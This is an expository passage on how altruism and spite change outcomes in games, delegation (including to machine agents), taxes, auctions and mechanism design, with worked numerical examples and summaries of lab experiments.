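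Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allow every possible preference, not just altruism weights. They find that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. When preferences are fully observable, a stable outcome must be efficient. Otherwise, a new type could treat everyone else as the existing population does, cooperate with its own kind, and do better than the rest. A single altruism weight cannot produce this behaviour, because it applies equally to every opponent. The spiteful firms in the quantity market are therefore stable against firms with other weights, but not against newcomers that recognise one another and agree to restrict output.

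Heifetz and colleagues also give an example in which players observe each other's preferences with some noise, and the population still doesn't settle on pure payoff maximisation. *Altruism and welfare when preferences are endogenous* finds that altruism survives whenever others can observe preferences well enough. According to the paper, any policy that raises the share of altruists increases material prosperity, but it can reduce some people's welfare as they judge it themselves.

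Altruism can also survive if altruists tend to meet each other. In *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution*, Alger and Weibull (2009) study two siblings who each choose how hard to work. Harder work makes a good harvest more likely, and a sibling with a good harvest may share it if the other's is bad. If both siblings become more altruistic by the same amount, they have less need to work because they can expect help, but they also want to have something to give. At intermediate levels of altruism, the first effect is stronger, and the siblings work less than selfish siblings would. But their welfare is highest when they are fully altruistic.

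Alger and Weibull find that the altruism weight that is stable under selection is below siblings' relatedness of one half, because a less altruistic sibling can work less and rely on the other's help. If siblings had no tendency to share preferences, only selfishness would survive. In simulations, harsher environments, where work brings smaller returns or harvests vary more, generally favour less altruism.

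In a later paper, *Homo Moralis* (2013), the same two economists study strangers whose preferences are hidden but who are more likely to meet their own type. Selection then favours the moral agents discussed earlier, with a moral weight equal to the strength of this tendency. When that strength is 0.5, each firm in the quantity market makes 4.3 units and earns 27.6, compared with 25 for selfish firms.

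### Deciding to care

People may also try to change their own preferences because they foresee the benefits. Amartya Sen's *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974) considers two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma who would both be better off, by their original preferences, if they acted as though they had different ones. He distinguishes people who want to cooperate whatever the other does from people with what he calls assurance-game preferences, who want to cooperate only if the other does too.

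A person who becomes altruistic alone can end up materially worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, someone who gives the other player's payoff more than 2/3 the weight of their own always cooperates. If both players are this altruistic, each gets 3, compared with 1 if both are selfish. If only one is, that player gets 0 and the selfish one gets 5. Choosing between selfishness and strong altruism is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, and a person who cares only about the material result would stay selfish.

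Someone with assurance preferences is not exposed in this way, provided the other person's preferences are known. They defect against a selfish person and get 1, as before. Two people with assurance preferences can both cooperate and get 3 each, although both defecting remains an equilibrium. Adopting these preferences therefore doesn't lower a person's payoff and may raise it. No altruism weight produces assurance preferences in this game, because altruists start cooperating with defectors at a lower weight than with cooperators.

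Werner Raub's *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations* (1990) treats adopting a preference as a decision in a game. People choose which preferences to act on but judge the results by the preferences they started with. Deliberately changing one's preferences is therefore a form of delegation, with one's later self as the manager.

If others can't tell whether a change of preference is real, a selfish person can claim to have assurance preferences and get 5 by defecting against anyone who believes the claim. Suppose an honest person's new preference lowers the value of exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2. If the other person cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the honest person cooperates only if p is above 1/2. People may also find it hard to adopt a preference at will, or to keep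 it when defecting would gain them 5.

### People who delegate to machine agents

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study people who let machines act for them. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road for passengers who may not share the cars' priorities. Each person (the *principal*) has one machine (the *agent*), and only the agents act. Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each from 0 to 1.

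| Measure | How it works | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | Puts the principal's and the agent's payoffs on a common scale and subtracts half the distance between them from 1 | The agent has the same preferences as its principal |
| Individual capability | Takes the agent's worst and best possible results, given the others' actions, and measures how far towards the best it gets | The agent always gets the best available result |
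| Collective alignment | Compares each agent's payoffs with the agents' total, giving more weight to stronger preferences | All agents have the same preferences |
| Collective capability | Measures how much of the gap between the agents' worst equilibrium and their best total they can close | The agents reach their best total, if they make no individual mistakes |

Perfect scores for individual alignment and capability don't ensure a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose, for example, that each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Faithful, capable agents both defect, and this is the only equilibrium. Each principal then gets 0.98 less than under mutual cooperation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

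Adding nearly perfect collective alignment doesn't solve the problem either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name an amount of money. Both receive the lower amount, but whoever named it also gets a small bonus, and the other pays a small penalty. The players agree almost completely about which outcomes are good, since both want the lower amount to be high. But each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the smallest amount allowed. As the number of options grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches its maximum.

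Sourbut and colleagues then derive an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff falls short of the highest possible average:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + ρ[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term bounds the losses from unfaithful agents. IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, Mᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K depends on how one measures distance. In the square brackets, w* is the agents' highest possible average payoff, w₀ is the average in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst average once they make individual mistakes. CC is the agents' collective capability, and ρ converts their units into the principals'.

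The remainder R arises because agents may weigh the principals wrongly. Suppose one agent's payoffs are ten times its principal's, while the other agent's payoffs equal its principal's. Each agent still has its principal's preferences, but if the agents cooperate to maximise their own total, they will count one principal ten times as heavily as the other. The result will be Pareto-efficient for the principals but may not maximise their total. R disappears if all agents use the same conversion rate or have identical preferences.

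In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the agents are faithful, make no mistakes and have a collective capability of 0. The limit is therefore 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which equals the actual loss.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so better alignment of one agent can lower the limit while making the actual outcome worse. The following invented game shows how. Its entries are the principals' payoffs, with principal 1's first.

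| | Agent 2 plays Left | Agent 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays Bottom** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Agent 2 is faithful. Agent 1 initially values each outcome as its principal does but adds 2 whenever it plays Top. It therefore always plays Top, agent 2 answers with Left, and the principals get 3 each. Without this bias, agent 1 always prefers Bottom, agent 2 switches to Right, and the principals get 2 each. The total falls from 6 to 4, and even the principal whose agent became more faithful is worse off.

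With straight-line distance and payoffs measured relative to their average, agent 1's individual alignment rises from 0.55 to 1. The upper limit on the average loss falls from 2 to 1, but the actual average loss rises from 0 to 1.

Sourbut and colleagues generated random games and varied one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. This result is compatible with the example, because a change that helps on average across many games can still do harm in some of them. In the small games they tested, with about ten outcomes, alignment had more effect than capability. They didn't study how principals respond to one another's choice of agent, which drives the contracts in Fershtman and Judd's model.

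Principal 1 would keep the biased agent if agent 2 could see which agent it faced. If principal 1 could remove the bias secretly, agent 2 would keep playing Left and principal 1 would get 4, so agent 2 has reason to doubt that the bias is still there. The two faithful agents could avoid the loss with a binding agreement to play Top and Left. Their collective capability would then be 1, and making agent 1 faithful would leave the total at 6.

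## Taxes, payments and auctions: changing incentives from outside

An owner who writes a manager's contract changes that one manager's incentives, in order to get ahead of the other owner. A government, or anyone else who sets the rules, can change everyone's payoffs at once and aim to raise total welfare W. This avoids the losses that come from improving one agent while the others stay the same. But whoever sets the rules has to calculate the right size for a tax or payment, which depends on what people already care about.

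### A tax calculated for selfish people

Suppose the owner of a workshop runs a noisy machine for x hours a week. This is worth 10x − x²/2 to the owner and costs the neighbours 4 per hour. A selfish owner runs it for 10 hours, gaining 50 while the neighbours lose 40, so W is 10. W is highest, at 18, when the machine runs for 6 hours, because at that point extra running time is worth 4 per hour to the owner, the same as the neighbours' loss. A tax of 4 per hour makes a selfish owner choose 6 hours. The tax doesn't reduce W, because somebody receives the money.

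If the owner has an altruism weight r of 0.5, they run the machine for 8 hours without the tax, and W is 16. With the tax, the choice depends on how the owner thinks about the revenue. An owner who ignores it counts 4 per hour for the tax and another 2 for the neighbours, and so stops at 4 hours. W is then 40 − 8 − 16 = 16, which is 2 below the best and the same as without the tax.

An owner who counts the revenue as a gain to others chooses 6 hours. Another hour would harm the neighbours by 4 and bring taxpayers 4 in revenue, so others as a group would lose nothing. The altruistic driver in the first section, who cancelled too many trips because of a toll, overlooked this gain to taxpayers.

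For owners who ignore the revenue, the right tax is 4(1 − r), or 2 when r is 0.5. In terms of the theory of second best, these owners already remove part of the distortion that the tax is meant to correct. No single tax is therefore right for owners with different values of r. If one workshop's owner is selfish and another's has a weight of 0.5, a tax of 4 loses 2 in total, and a tax of 3 loses 1, split equally between the workshops. If both owners count the revenue, a tax of 4 is right for both.

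### When honesty survives altruism

To set this tax, the government has to know how much the noise bothers the neighbours. Often only the people affected know such things, and they may have reasons to exaggerate. *Mechanism design* is the study of rules under which people report information, and their reports determine an outcome and payments.

Such rules often work by making honesty the best choice for a selfish person. Altruism doesn't upset them if honesty is also best for everyone together. More precisely, suppose that when all the others are honest, being honest gives an agent both its highest possible material payoff h and the highest possible W. An agent with weight r maximises

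(1 − r)h + rW.

If r is between 0 and 1, neither 1 − r nor r is negative. Honesty maximises both h and W, so it also maximises this sum. Everyone being honest is still an equilibrium, even if the agents have different weights and the organiser doesn't know them. Within this range, neither a one-sided change nor a joint change gives anyone a reason to start lying.

The proof doesn't cover spite, because a spiteful agent puts a negative weight on W. Suppose a hospital pays a porter 1.5 for reporting a fault. Reporting costs the porter 1 and saves other people 5. The porter gains 0.5, and the others gain 3.5 after paying the reward. A selfish or altruistic porter reports the fault, but one who puts a weight of −0.2 on the others' gain doesn't, because 0.5 − 0.2 × 3.5 is negative.

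The best-known rules that satisfy the condition are *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms*. They choose the outcome with the highest total reported value and charge each agent the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total value. Suppose a town is deciding where to build a playground, which would be worth 5 to Ann in the north and 2 each to Ben and Cat in the south. The town builds it in the north, where the total is higher. Without Ann, it would have built in the south, and Ben and Cat would have gained a total of 4. Ann therefore pays 4, and Ben and Cat pay nothing.

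To see why honesty is best, write K for the highest total value the others could get if the agent were absent. The agent pays K minus the value that the others report for the chosen outcome. If the others are honest, the agent's own value plus theirs is the total value of the outcome. This is also W, as long as W includes the organiser's revenue, because the payments then cancel. So

h = W − K.

An honest report leads to the outcome with the highest W. Since the agent can't affect K, it also leads to the highest h.

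The equation also shows that the others and the organiser together get K whatever the agent reports. In the example, Ben, Cat and the organiser get 4 between them if the playground is in the south, and the organiser gets 4 from Ann if it is in the north. An agent who gives them all the same weight therefore cannot help or harm them as a group, so honesty remains best even if that agent is spiteful.

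But Ann might care about Ben and Cat but not about the organiser's revenue. She gets 5 − 4 = 1 if the playground is in the north. If she reports a value of 2 or less, the playground goes in the south and Ben and Cat pay nothing, so they get 4 in total, which she values at 4r. If r is above 1/4, she therefore understates her value, and W falls from 5 to 4 even though nobody else has changed their report. The loss occurs because Ann's new concern leaves out the people who would have received her money.

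The result also requires everyone else to be honest. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With one item for sale, this is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Suppose you value the item at 0.8, and a rival who values it at 0.6 bids 0.9 by mistake. If you are selfish, you bid honestly even if you know about the mistake, so the rival wins and W is 0.6. If you know about the mistake and put a weight above 1/3 on everyone's payoff, including the seller's, you would rather bid above 0.9, which loses you 0.1 but raises W to 0.8.

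### Reforming one of two spiteful bidders

In most auctions, bidders are more likely to feel spite than altruism, especially if they will compete again later. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, in which Cellcom had to pay 30% more than its competitor Pelephone for a worse bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained on Twitter that the other bidders had chosen to hurt the company. Cellcom also argued in court that the auction's design allowed spiteful bidding, but it lost.

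In a second-price auction, a losing bidder can harm the winner by bidding more, because the losing bid sets the price. A bidder who resents only the rival has a reason to do this, but one who gives the rival and the seller equal weight does not, because the seller gains exactly what the winner loses.

Suppose two bidders each have a value for the item that is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and each knows only their own value. The price only moves money to the seller, so W is the winner's value. If both bidders are selfish, they bid their values, the item goes to the bidder who values it more, and W is 0.667 on average.

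Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, study bidders who are all equally spiteful. If both bidders put a weight of −s on the other's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which a bidder with value v bids

((1 + s)v + s) / (1 + 2s).

When s is 0.5, the bid is 0.75v + 0.25, so someone who values the item at 0.4 bids 0.55. Both bidders overbid, but they follow the same rule and bid more when their value is higher, so the item still goes to the bidder who values it more. Spite transfers money to the seller without lowering W.

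*Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2007) finds the same behaviour but measures spite differently, giving bidders a weight of 1 − a on their own profit and a on the rival's loss. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (Chen and Kempe, 2012) restates the result as a bid of (v + a)/(1 + a). Since s = a/(1 − a), an s of 0.5 corresponds to an a of 1/3, and both formulas give a bid of 0.75v + 0.25.

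Now suppose one bidder gives up spite and becomes purely selfish. This bidder bids honestly. To find the other's best bid b, consider raising it very slightly. If the honest rival's value is just above b, the spiteful bidder now wins and gains v − b. If the rival's value is higher still, which has probability 1 − b, the rival still wins but pays slightly more, which is worth s per unit to the spiteful bidder. The best bid is where these effects cancel:

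(v − b) + s(1 − b) = 0, so b = (v + s)/(1 + s).

Morgan and colleagues work out the case s = 1, where the best bid is (v + 1)/2. The general formula also follows from Sharma and Sandholm's *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (2010) if one bidder's spite is zero.

The spiteful bidder now sometimes wins an item that the honest one values more. This happens when the honest bidder's value lies between v and b, a gap of s(1 − v)/(1 + s). The probability of a wrong result equals this gap, and the average loss when it happens is half the gap. Multiplying the two and averaging over all values of v gives an expected loss of

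s² / (6(1 + s)²).

When s is 0.5, the loss is about 0.019. The table gives average payoffs for that case.

| | Bidder who reforms first | Other bidder | Seller | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both spiteful | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Only the first reformed | 0.074 | 0.148 | 0.426 | 0.648 |
| Both reformed | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

If only one bidder reforms, that bidder ends up slightly worse off, and the one who stays spiteful gains most. If both reform, the loss of W disappears and both are better off than at the start.

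The fall in W has two causes. One honest bid and one inflated bid don't rank the bidders correctly, so W would fall by about 0.010 even if the other bidder kept bidding 0.75v + 0.25. The rest of the fall comes from the other bidder changing its bid. The first cause doesn't contradict the fixed-actions result, because neither bidder cares about the seller. The bidders' combined payoff would rise from 0.167 to 0.25, but the seller would lose more than they gained.

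The other bidder's response accounts for the remaining 0.008. Winning by accident costs less against an honest rival, because the price is lower, so the spiteful bidder overbids more. With a value of 0.4 for the item, they now bid 0.6 instead of 0.55. Sharma and Sandholm use the term *expressed* spite for the spite that a bidder's behaviour suggests. Here it doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the bidder's preference hasn't changed.

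Altruism that leaves out the seller causes a similar loss. If one of two selfish bidders starts giving the other's payoff a weight of r, that bidder bids (v − r)/(1 − r), or zero if v is below r. The expected loss is r²/6, which is 0.042 when r is 0.5. For example, with r at 0.5, an altruist who values the item at 0.6 bids only 0.2 and loses it to a rival who values it at 0.4. If the altruist also gave the seller's payoff a weight of 0.5, they would bid their full value of 0.6.

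Spite also affects which kind of auction earns more for the seller. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays their own bid. With two equally spiteful bidders (s = 0.5), the seller expects 0.4 from a first-price auction and 0.5 from a second-price one, compared with 0.333 from either if the bidders are selfish. Sharma and Sandholm report that very unequal spite can reverse this ranking. But in their first-price example, the more spiteful bidder sometimes bids as much as 0.90 against a rival who never bids above about 0.50. That bidder could bid less and still be certain to win, so the example isn't an equilibrium.

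It is also unclear how common this kind of spite is. Morgan and colleagues argue that spite explains why people in laboratory second-price auctions bid above their values, which risk aversion can't explain. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* reports spiteful overbidding when participants know each other's values, but not when values are private, as they are in this example.

### Rules that spite cannot exploit

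An organiser could look for an auction in which bidders can't harm one another. Aradhye and colleagues study very weakly spiteful bidders, who first maximise their own payoffs and harm others only when doing so doesn't reduce those payoffs. A second-price auction fails even with these bidders, because a losing bidder can raise the price the winner pays without reducing its own payoff.

Aradhye and colleagues prove that *threshold mechanisms* are the only auctions in which honest bidders never lose money and no bidder can gain by lying, or harm others by lying without losing anything themselves. In these auctions, the seller puts the bidders in a fixed order and offers each in turn the item at a price set in advance. The first to accept gets it. Nobody's bid affects anyone else's price, so a losing bidder can't make the winner pay more.

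The drawback of this protection is that a threshold mechanism treats bidders differently depending on their place in the order, and it may sell to an earlier bidder when a later one values the item more. Aradhye and colleagues show that if the auction must also treat all bidders alike, or ensure that no loser outbids the winner, the only mechanism that still gives this protection is one that never sells the item.

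With the two bidders above, the best threshold mechanism offers the item to the first bidder for 0.5 and gives it to the second for free if the first refuses, for an average W of 0.625. A second-price auction with one honest and one spiteful bidder does at least as well for every s up to 1. The threshold mechanism also doesn't stop bidders who will pay to harm a rival. A first bidder with a weight of −0.5 who values the item at 0.3 would buy it for 0.5, losing 0.2, to keep the second from getting it for free, since it is worth 0.5 to the second on average.

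It is easier to protect bidders from one another on average than in every case. *An Externality-Robust Auction* builds on Bierbrauer and Netzer's (2014) condition that a bidder who departs from the equilibrium, while everyone else follows it, must not change the others' expected payoffs. If this holds, the equilibrium survives even when bidders are altruistic, spiteful or averse to inequality, because they cannot help or hurt the others on average by departing from it.

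The following invented auction meets this condition for the same two bidders. The higher bid wins, and each bidder pays the other half the square of their own bid. If you bid b against an honest rival, you win with probability b. Your expected payoff is

vb − b²/2,

plus whatever the rival pays you, which doesn't depend on your bid. This is highest when you bid your value. The rival wins when their value is above b, which is worth (1 − b²)/2 to them on average, and also receives b²/2 from you. These add up to 1/2 whatever you bid.

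When you bid more, your payment therefore exactly makes up for the rival's lower chance of winning. Honest bidding remains an equilibrium, and W remains 0.667, even if one or both bidders become spiteful or altruistic. By charging each bidder a fixed fee of 1/6, the seller can earn the same average revenue as in an ordinary second-price auction with selfish bidders.

For this auction to work, the organiser must know how likely different values are, and the bidders must not know each other's values. A bidder who knew they would lose would bid zero to avoid the payment. Paying losers can also be useful for other reasons. *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) finds that the best auction for spiteful bidders sometimes subsidises losers.

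### When the players promise the payments

Without an outside organiser, the players may try to pay one another to behave well. Suppose Ann and Ben face the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and only Ann can make a binding promise. She promises to pay Ben 1.01 if he cooperates. She still defects, because that is better for her whatever he does. Since Ann defects, Ben now gets 1.01 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. Ann gets 3.99, Ben gets 1.01, and W rises from 2 to 5.

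Two such promises would seem to do even better. If each player promises the other 2.01 for cooperating, both prefer to cooperate whatever the other does. The payments cancel, each player gets 3, and W reaches its maximum of 6.

But Ann can do better by changing her promise. She can offer Ben 1.01 if he cooperates and also promise to return any money he pays her for cooperating, which removes her own reason to cooperate. They are then back in the situation where only Ann had made a promise, and she gets 3.99 instead of 3. Ben can use the same method against any promise Ann makes. They can't both get 3.99, because W is never more than 6. So whatever two promises they make, at least one of them would want to change theirs.

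Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (journal version 2005), analyse games in which all players can make binding promises of this kind before they act. They find that the outcome is not always efficient, even though the players know everything about the game and can make contracts at no cost. Their examples include contributions to public goods, competition between firms and the use of common resources. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can reach more outcomes that are efficient in a certain sense if they take turns making offers than if they make them at the same time.

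An organiser who doesn't care which player gets more could solve Ann and Ben's problem with a fine of 2.01 for defecting. If the other player cooperates, defecting would then give 2.99 and cooperating 3, and if the other player defects, defecting would give −1.01 and cooperating 0. Both would cooperate and nobody would pay the fine. Ann and Ben fail to reach this outcome because each of them uses promises to get a larger share.

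### Allowing for people with different motives

The invented auction was robust because it removed bidders' influence on one another's expected payoffs. In *Robust mechanism design and social preferences*, Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2017) look for mechanisms that work both for selfish people and for people with social preferences of different kinds and strengths. They study two standard problems: trade between a buyer and a seller who each have private information, and redistributive income taxation. They show that some of the usual solutions to each problem fail if people have social preferences.

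One reason is that an organiser who wants to keep as much money as possible will pay people only just enough to be honest. Suppose a broker arranges a sale and asks the buyer how much the goods are worth. The payoffs for a buyer who values them highly are:

| | Buyer | Seller | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer is honest | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Buyer understates the value | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |

A selfish buyer is honest, but gains only 0.1 more from honesty than from lying. A buyer who puts a weight of −0.05 on the seller's payoff lies, because honesty is then worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 to the buyer and lying is worth 1.9 − 0.05 = 1.85. This small amount of spite reduces the total from 9 to 3.9.

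The broker can prevent this by giving honest buyers 2.5 instead of 2. Everyone with a weight of −0.2 or more, including altruists, is then willing to be honest. But the broker earns 2.5 from each honest buyer instead of 3. The change is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the buyers would otherwise lie.

*Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences* (the project's 2014 version) reports a similar trade-off. In the laboratory, a mechanism that would be optimal for selfish people led a non-negligible fraction of participants to deviate from the intended behaviour. A robust mechanism controlled behaviour, but it was more profitable than the first only if deviations were frequent enough. An organiser therefore needs to know roughly how common social preferences are, even if it can't tell which individuals have them.

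### Payments that change what people care about

So far, taxes and payments have changed what people do without changing their preferences. In practice, they may change both.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes arrived late, so a teacher had to stay after closing time. They recorded how many parents came late over four weeks, then introduced a fine for lateness that lasted twelve weeks. The number of late parents rose significantly and didn't fall when the fine ended.

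The parents may have felt they owed the teacher some consideration, until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. But their concern for the teacher may not have changed. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that a penalty can also change what people know. Parents may have been unsure what would happen if they were often late, and then learned that the only consequence was a fine.

In the workshop example, the effect of losing goodwill depends on the size of the tax. The table compares two owners, one who keeps a weight of 0.5 and ignores the revenue, and one who becomes selfish as soon as there is a tax.

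| Tax per hour | Hours and W if the weight stays at 0.5 | Hours and W if any tax makes the owner selfish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours, W = 16 | 8 hours, W = 16 |
| 1 | 7 hours, W = 17.5 | 9 hours, W = 13.5 |
| 2 | 6 hours, W = 18 | 8 hours, W = 16 |
| 4 | 4 hours, W = 16 | 6 hours, W = 18 |

If the tax destroys the owner's good will, a small tax does harm because it is weaker than the concern it replaces. A tax of 4 is then best, because it is large enough to work without good will. But if the government later abolishes the tax and the owner stays selfish, the machine runs for 10 hours and W falls to 10, well below where it started. If good will survives the tax, a tax of 4 is too high and a tax of 2 is best. So the possibility of losing good will can be a reason for a larger tax or for no tax.

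*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveys fifty experiments on how incentives and social preferences interact. Incentives are sometimes less effective than they would be among selfish people, or even counterproductive. They can also strengthen people's social preferences, but this appears to be less common.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe four ways in which an incentive can have these effects. It can reveal something about the person who introduced it, such as a lack of trust. It can suggest what kind of behaviour is appropriate, as when a fine makes lateness seem like something people can buy. It can make people who dislike being controlled feel less free. It can also affect how people acquire new preferences. The first three can act immediately, while the fourth may continue after the incentive ends.

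These causes call for different remedies. If people resent a fine because it signals distrust, it may help to explain the harm the fine is meant to prevent, or to let the people affected choose the fine. Neither would help much if people had learned that the penalty was small. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that well-designed fines and subsidies can keep the loss of good will small, and may even make incentives and social preferences reinforce each other.

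In an earlier version of the survey, Bowles and Reyes (2009) compare the problem to the *Lucas critique* in economics, which warns against predicting a new policy's effects from behaviour under the old one. The honest-play result has the same limitation. It covers any weights between 0 and 1, so it still applies if a payment changes people's weights within that range, but not if the payment makes them spiteful or makes them stop caring about some of the people whose payoffs count towards W.

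## What experiments with people and learning programs show

To test directly whether one agent's altruism can lower total welfare W, researchers would raise the altruism weight r of one person chosen at random, leave everyone else's preferences alone, and measure how W changes once the others respond. They can't just give a person a new weight, but they can measure how generous people already are, or pay people partly according to what somebody else earns. They have more control over computer programs, because they can write a program's objective.

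### Generosity in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, measured the altruism of 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area. The participants first played a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with different partners. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another. The computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and players couldn't tell whether a partner had defected on purpose.

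Afterwards, each participant divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who would take part in a later study. Economists call this a *dictator game* because the recipient has no say. Forty-five percent of participants gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

When cooperating gave the partner only 3 units, people who gave money in the dictator game cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than those who didn't. With a benefit this small and choices reversed this often, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium for selfish players. At the higher benefits, where selfish players can also sustain cooperation, the difference was about 4 points and not statistically significant. Most participants said that maximising their own long-term earnings was a stronger reason to cooperate than helping their partner.

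This fits the idea that altruism matters less when selfish people already have a reason to cooperate. But it doesn't fit very well with a simple model of altruism, in which people give some weight to their partner's payoff. When cooperating costs 2 and gives the partner 8, the model predicts that anyone with a weight above 1/4 will cooperate whatever the partner does. Dreber and colleagues find that this kind of model predicts too much cooperation when the benefits are large.

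Dreber and colleagues also looked for signs that altruists punish less. A player is *lenient* if they keep cooperating after a partner's first defection. People who gave money were not significantly more lenient, but the estimated difference was smaller than its standard error, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. At the lowest benefit, givers were more likely to return to cooperation after punishing someone. At the higher benefits, this was true only when the researchers measured how much people gave instead of whether they gave. The experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, described earlier, is clearer evidence that altruists punish less.

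Even a precise result from this game would be weak evidence about whether altruism undermines threats. Here a player gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator and loses 2 by cooperating with a defector. Because these amounts are equal, and leaving the reversed choices aside, there is no range of altruism where players still need the threat of mutual defection but no longer believe it, as there was in the earlier repeated game.

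The experiment also compares different people rather than changing anyone's altruism, and generous people may differ from others in other ways that affect how they play. Their partners didn't know who was generous, so they could respond only to what they saw in the game. The dictator game came last, so earlier winnings may have affected how much people gave, although the main results hold after controlling for earnings.

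### How strongly do other people respond?

A change in one person's altruism can do harm through other people's responses only if those responses are strong enough. In the earlier experiment on income transfers, individuals responded less strongly than Warr's theory predicts, but the experiment changed their incomes, not how much they cared about others.

Experiments on delegation come closer, because they change what one decision-maker has a reason to pursue. *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) tested Fershtman and Judd's prediction that owners will reward managers for sales. The participants were 72 students in Berlin, half acting as owners and half as managers.

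The price was 60 minus total output, and production was free. At the start of each of 15 "years", each owner chose between a plain contract that rewarded profit and one that added a bonus for sales. Both managers saw both contracts before choosing their output. In the first version, the same two firms met throughout, and their managers chose output four times a year. In the second, the firms changed rivals every year. In the third, they did too, but the managers chose output only once a year.

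| | Theory | Same rival throughout | New rival each year, four choices | New rival each year, one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who chose the bonus | 100% | 18% | 16% | 27% |
| Output per firm, both on plain contracts | 20 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Output of a manager with a bonus, facing a plain contract | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| Output of a manager on a plain contract, facing a bonus | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

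Owners rarely chose the bonus because it did not bring the expected cut in the rival's output, as the last row shows. A manager on a plain contract should have cut output from 20 to 16 when the rival had a bonus. Managers who met the same rival several times instead produced more than they did against a rival on a plain contract, and those who met a rival only once hardly changed their output.

In the version with the same rival throughout, an owner who alone chose the bonus earned 293 on average, while theory predicts about 450. Judging from average output, owners earned roughly 420 each when both used plain contracts. Owners who avoided the bonus therefore made the most profitable choice, given how managers actually behaved.

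Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than a rival and gave up some pay to hold the rival back. If so, the managers on plain contracts already had preferences that the theory leaves out, and these preferences reversed their response. The evidence on mixed contracts comes from only 83 cases, and the owners chose the contracts, so the firms in these cases may have differed from the rest.

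### Paying people to care about a rival

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, gave principals more choice. Their 180 participants in Tilburg played in principal-agent pairs, and each principal set how much weight their own agent's pay gave to each of the two principals' earnings. In effect, principals could choose any altruism weight from −0.5 upwards. The agents' actions were complements in half the sessions and substitutes in the other half.

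The theory predicts that pay contracts will be altruistic when actions are complements and spiteful when they are substitutes, as in the earlier price and quantity markets. The table shows the contracts as altruism weights.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted altruism weight | 0.67 | −0.29 |
| Weight in the average contract | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Reaction slope predicted at that weight | 0.34 | −0.29 |
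| Reaction slope implied by agents' choices | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| Principals' equilibrium payoff if all weights are 0 | 44.4 | 73.5 |
| Principals' equilibrium payoff at the predicted weights | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Principals' actual payoff | 44.6 | 64.5 |

The prediction held well for substitutes, and principals earned less than they would have if every agent had pursued only its own principal's payoff. Under complements, principals chose slightly spiteful contracts on average, although altruistic contracts on both sides could have raised their payoffs by half.

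The fourth row comes from Potters and Yang's estimates of how agents responded to both contracts. When the actions were substitutes, a one-unit increase in the weight on a principal's own payoff led that principal's agent to raise its action by 1.40 and the rival agent to lower its action by 0.11, a reaction slope of −0.08 (−0.11/1.40). The agents responded in the direction the theory predicts, but much less strongly. If one person's altruism drew a response this weak from another, it would lower W only if the other's action were worth about 13 times as much at the margin.

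This is useful evidence about one-sided changes because Potters and Yang matched the pairs at random, so an agent couldn't influence which contract the rival had. But being paid for someone else's success isn't the same as caring about it, and people also have their own preferences. Under complements, agents cooperated more than their contracts gave them reason to. Potters and Yang calculate that, given this behaviour, a slightly spiteful contract was best for principals in both games, with a weight, in the usual units, of −0.09 under complements and −0.14 under substitutes.

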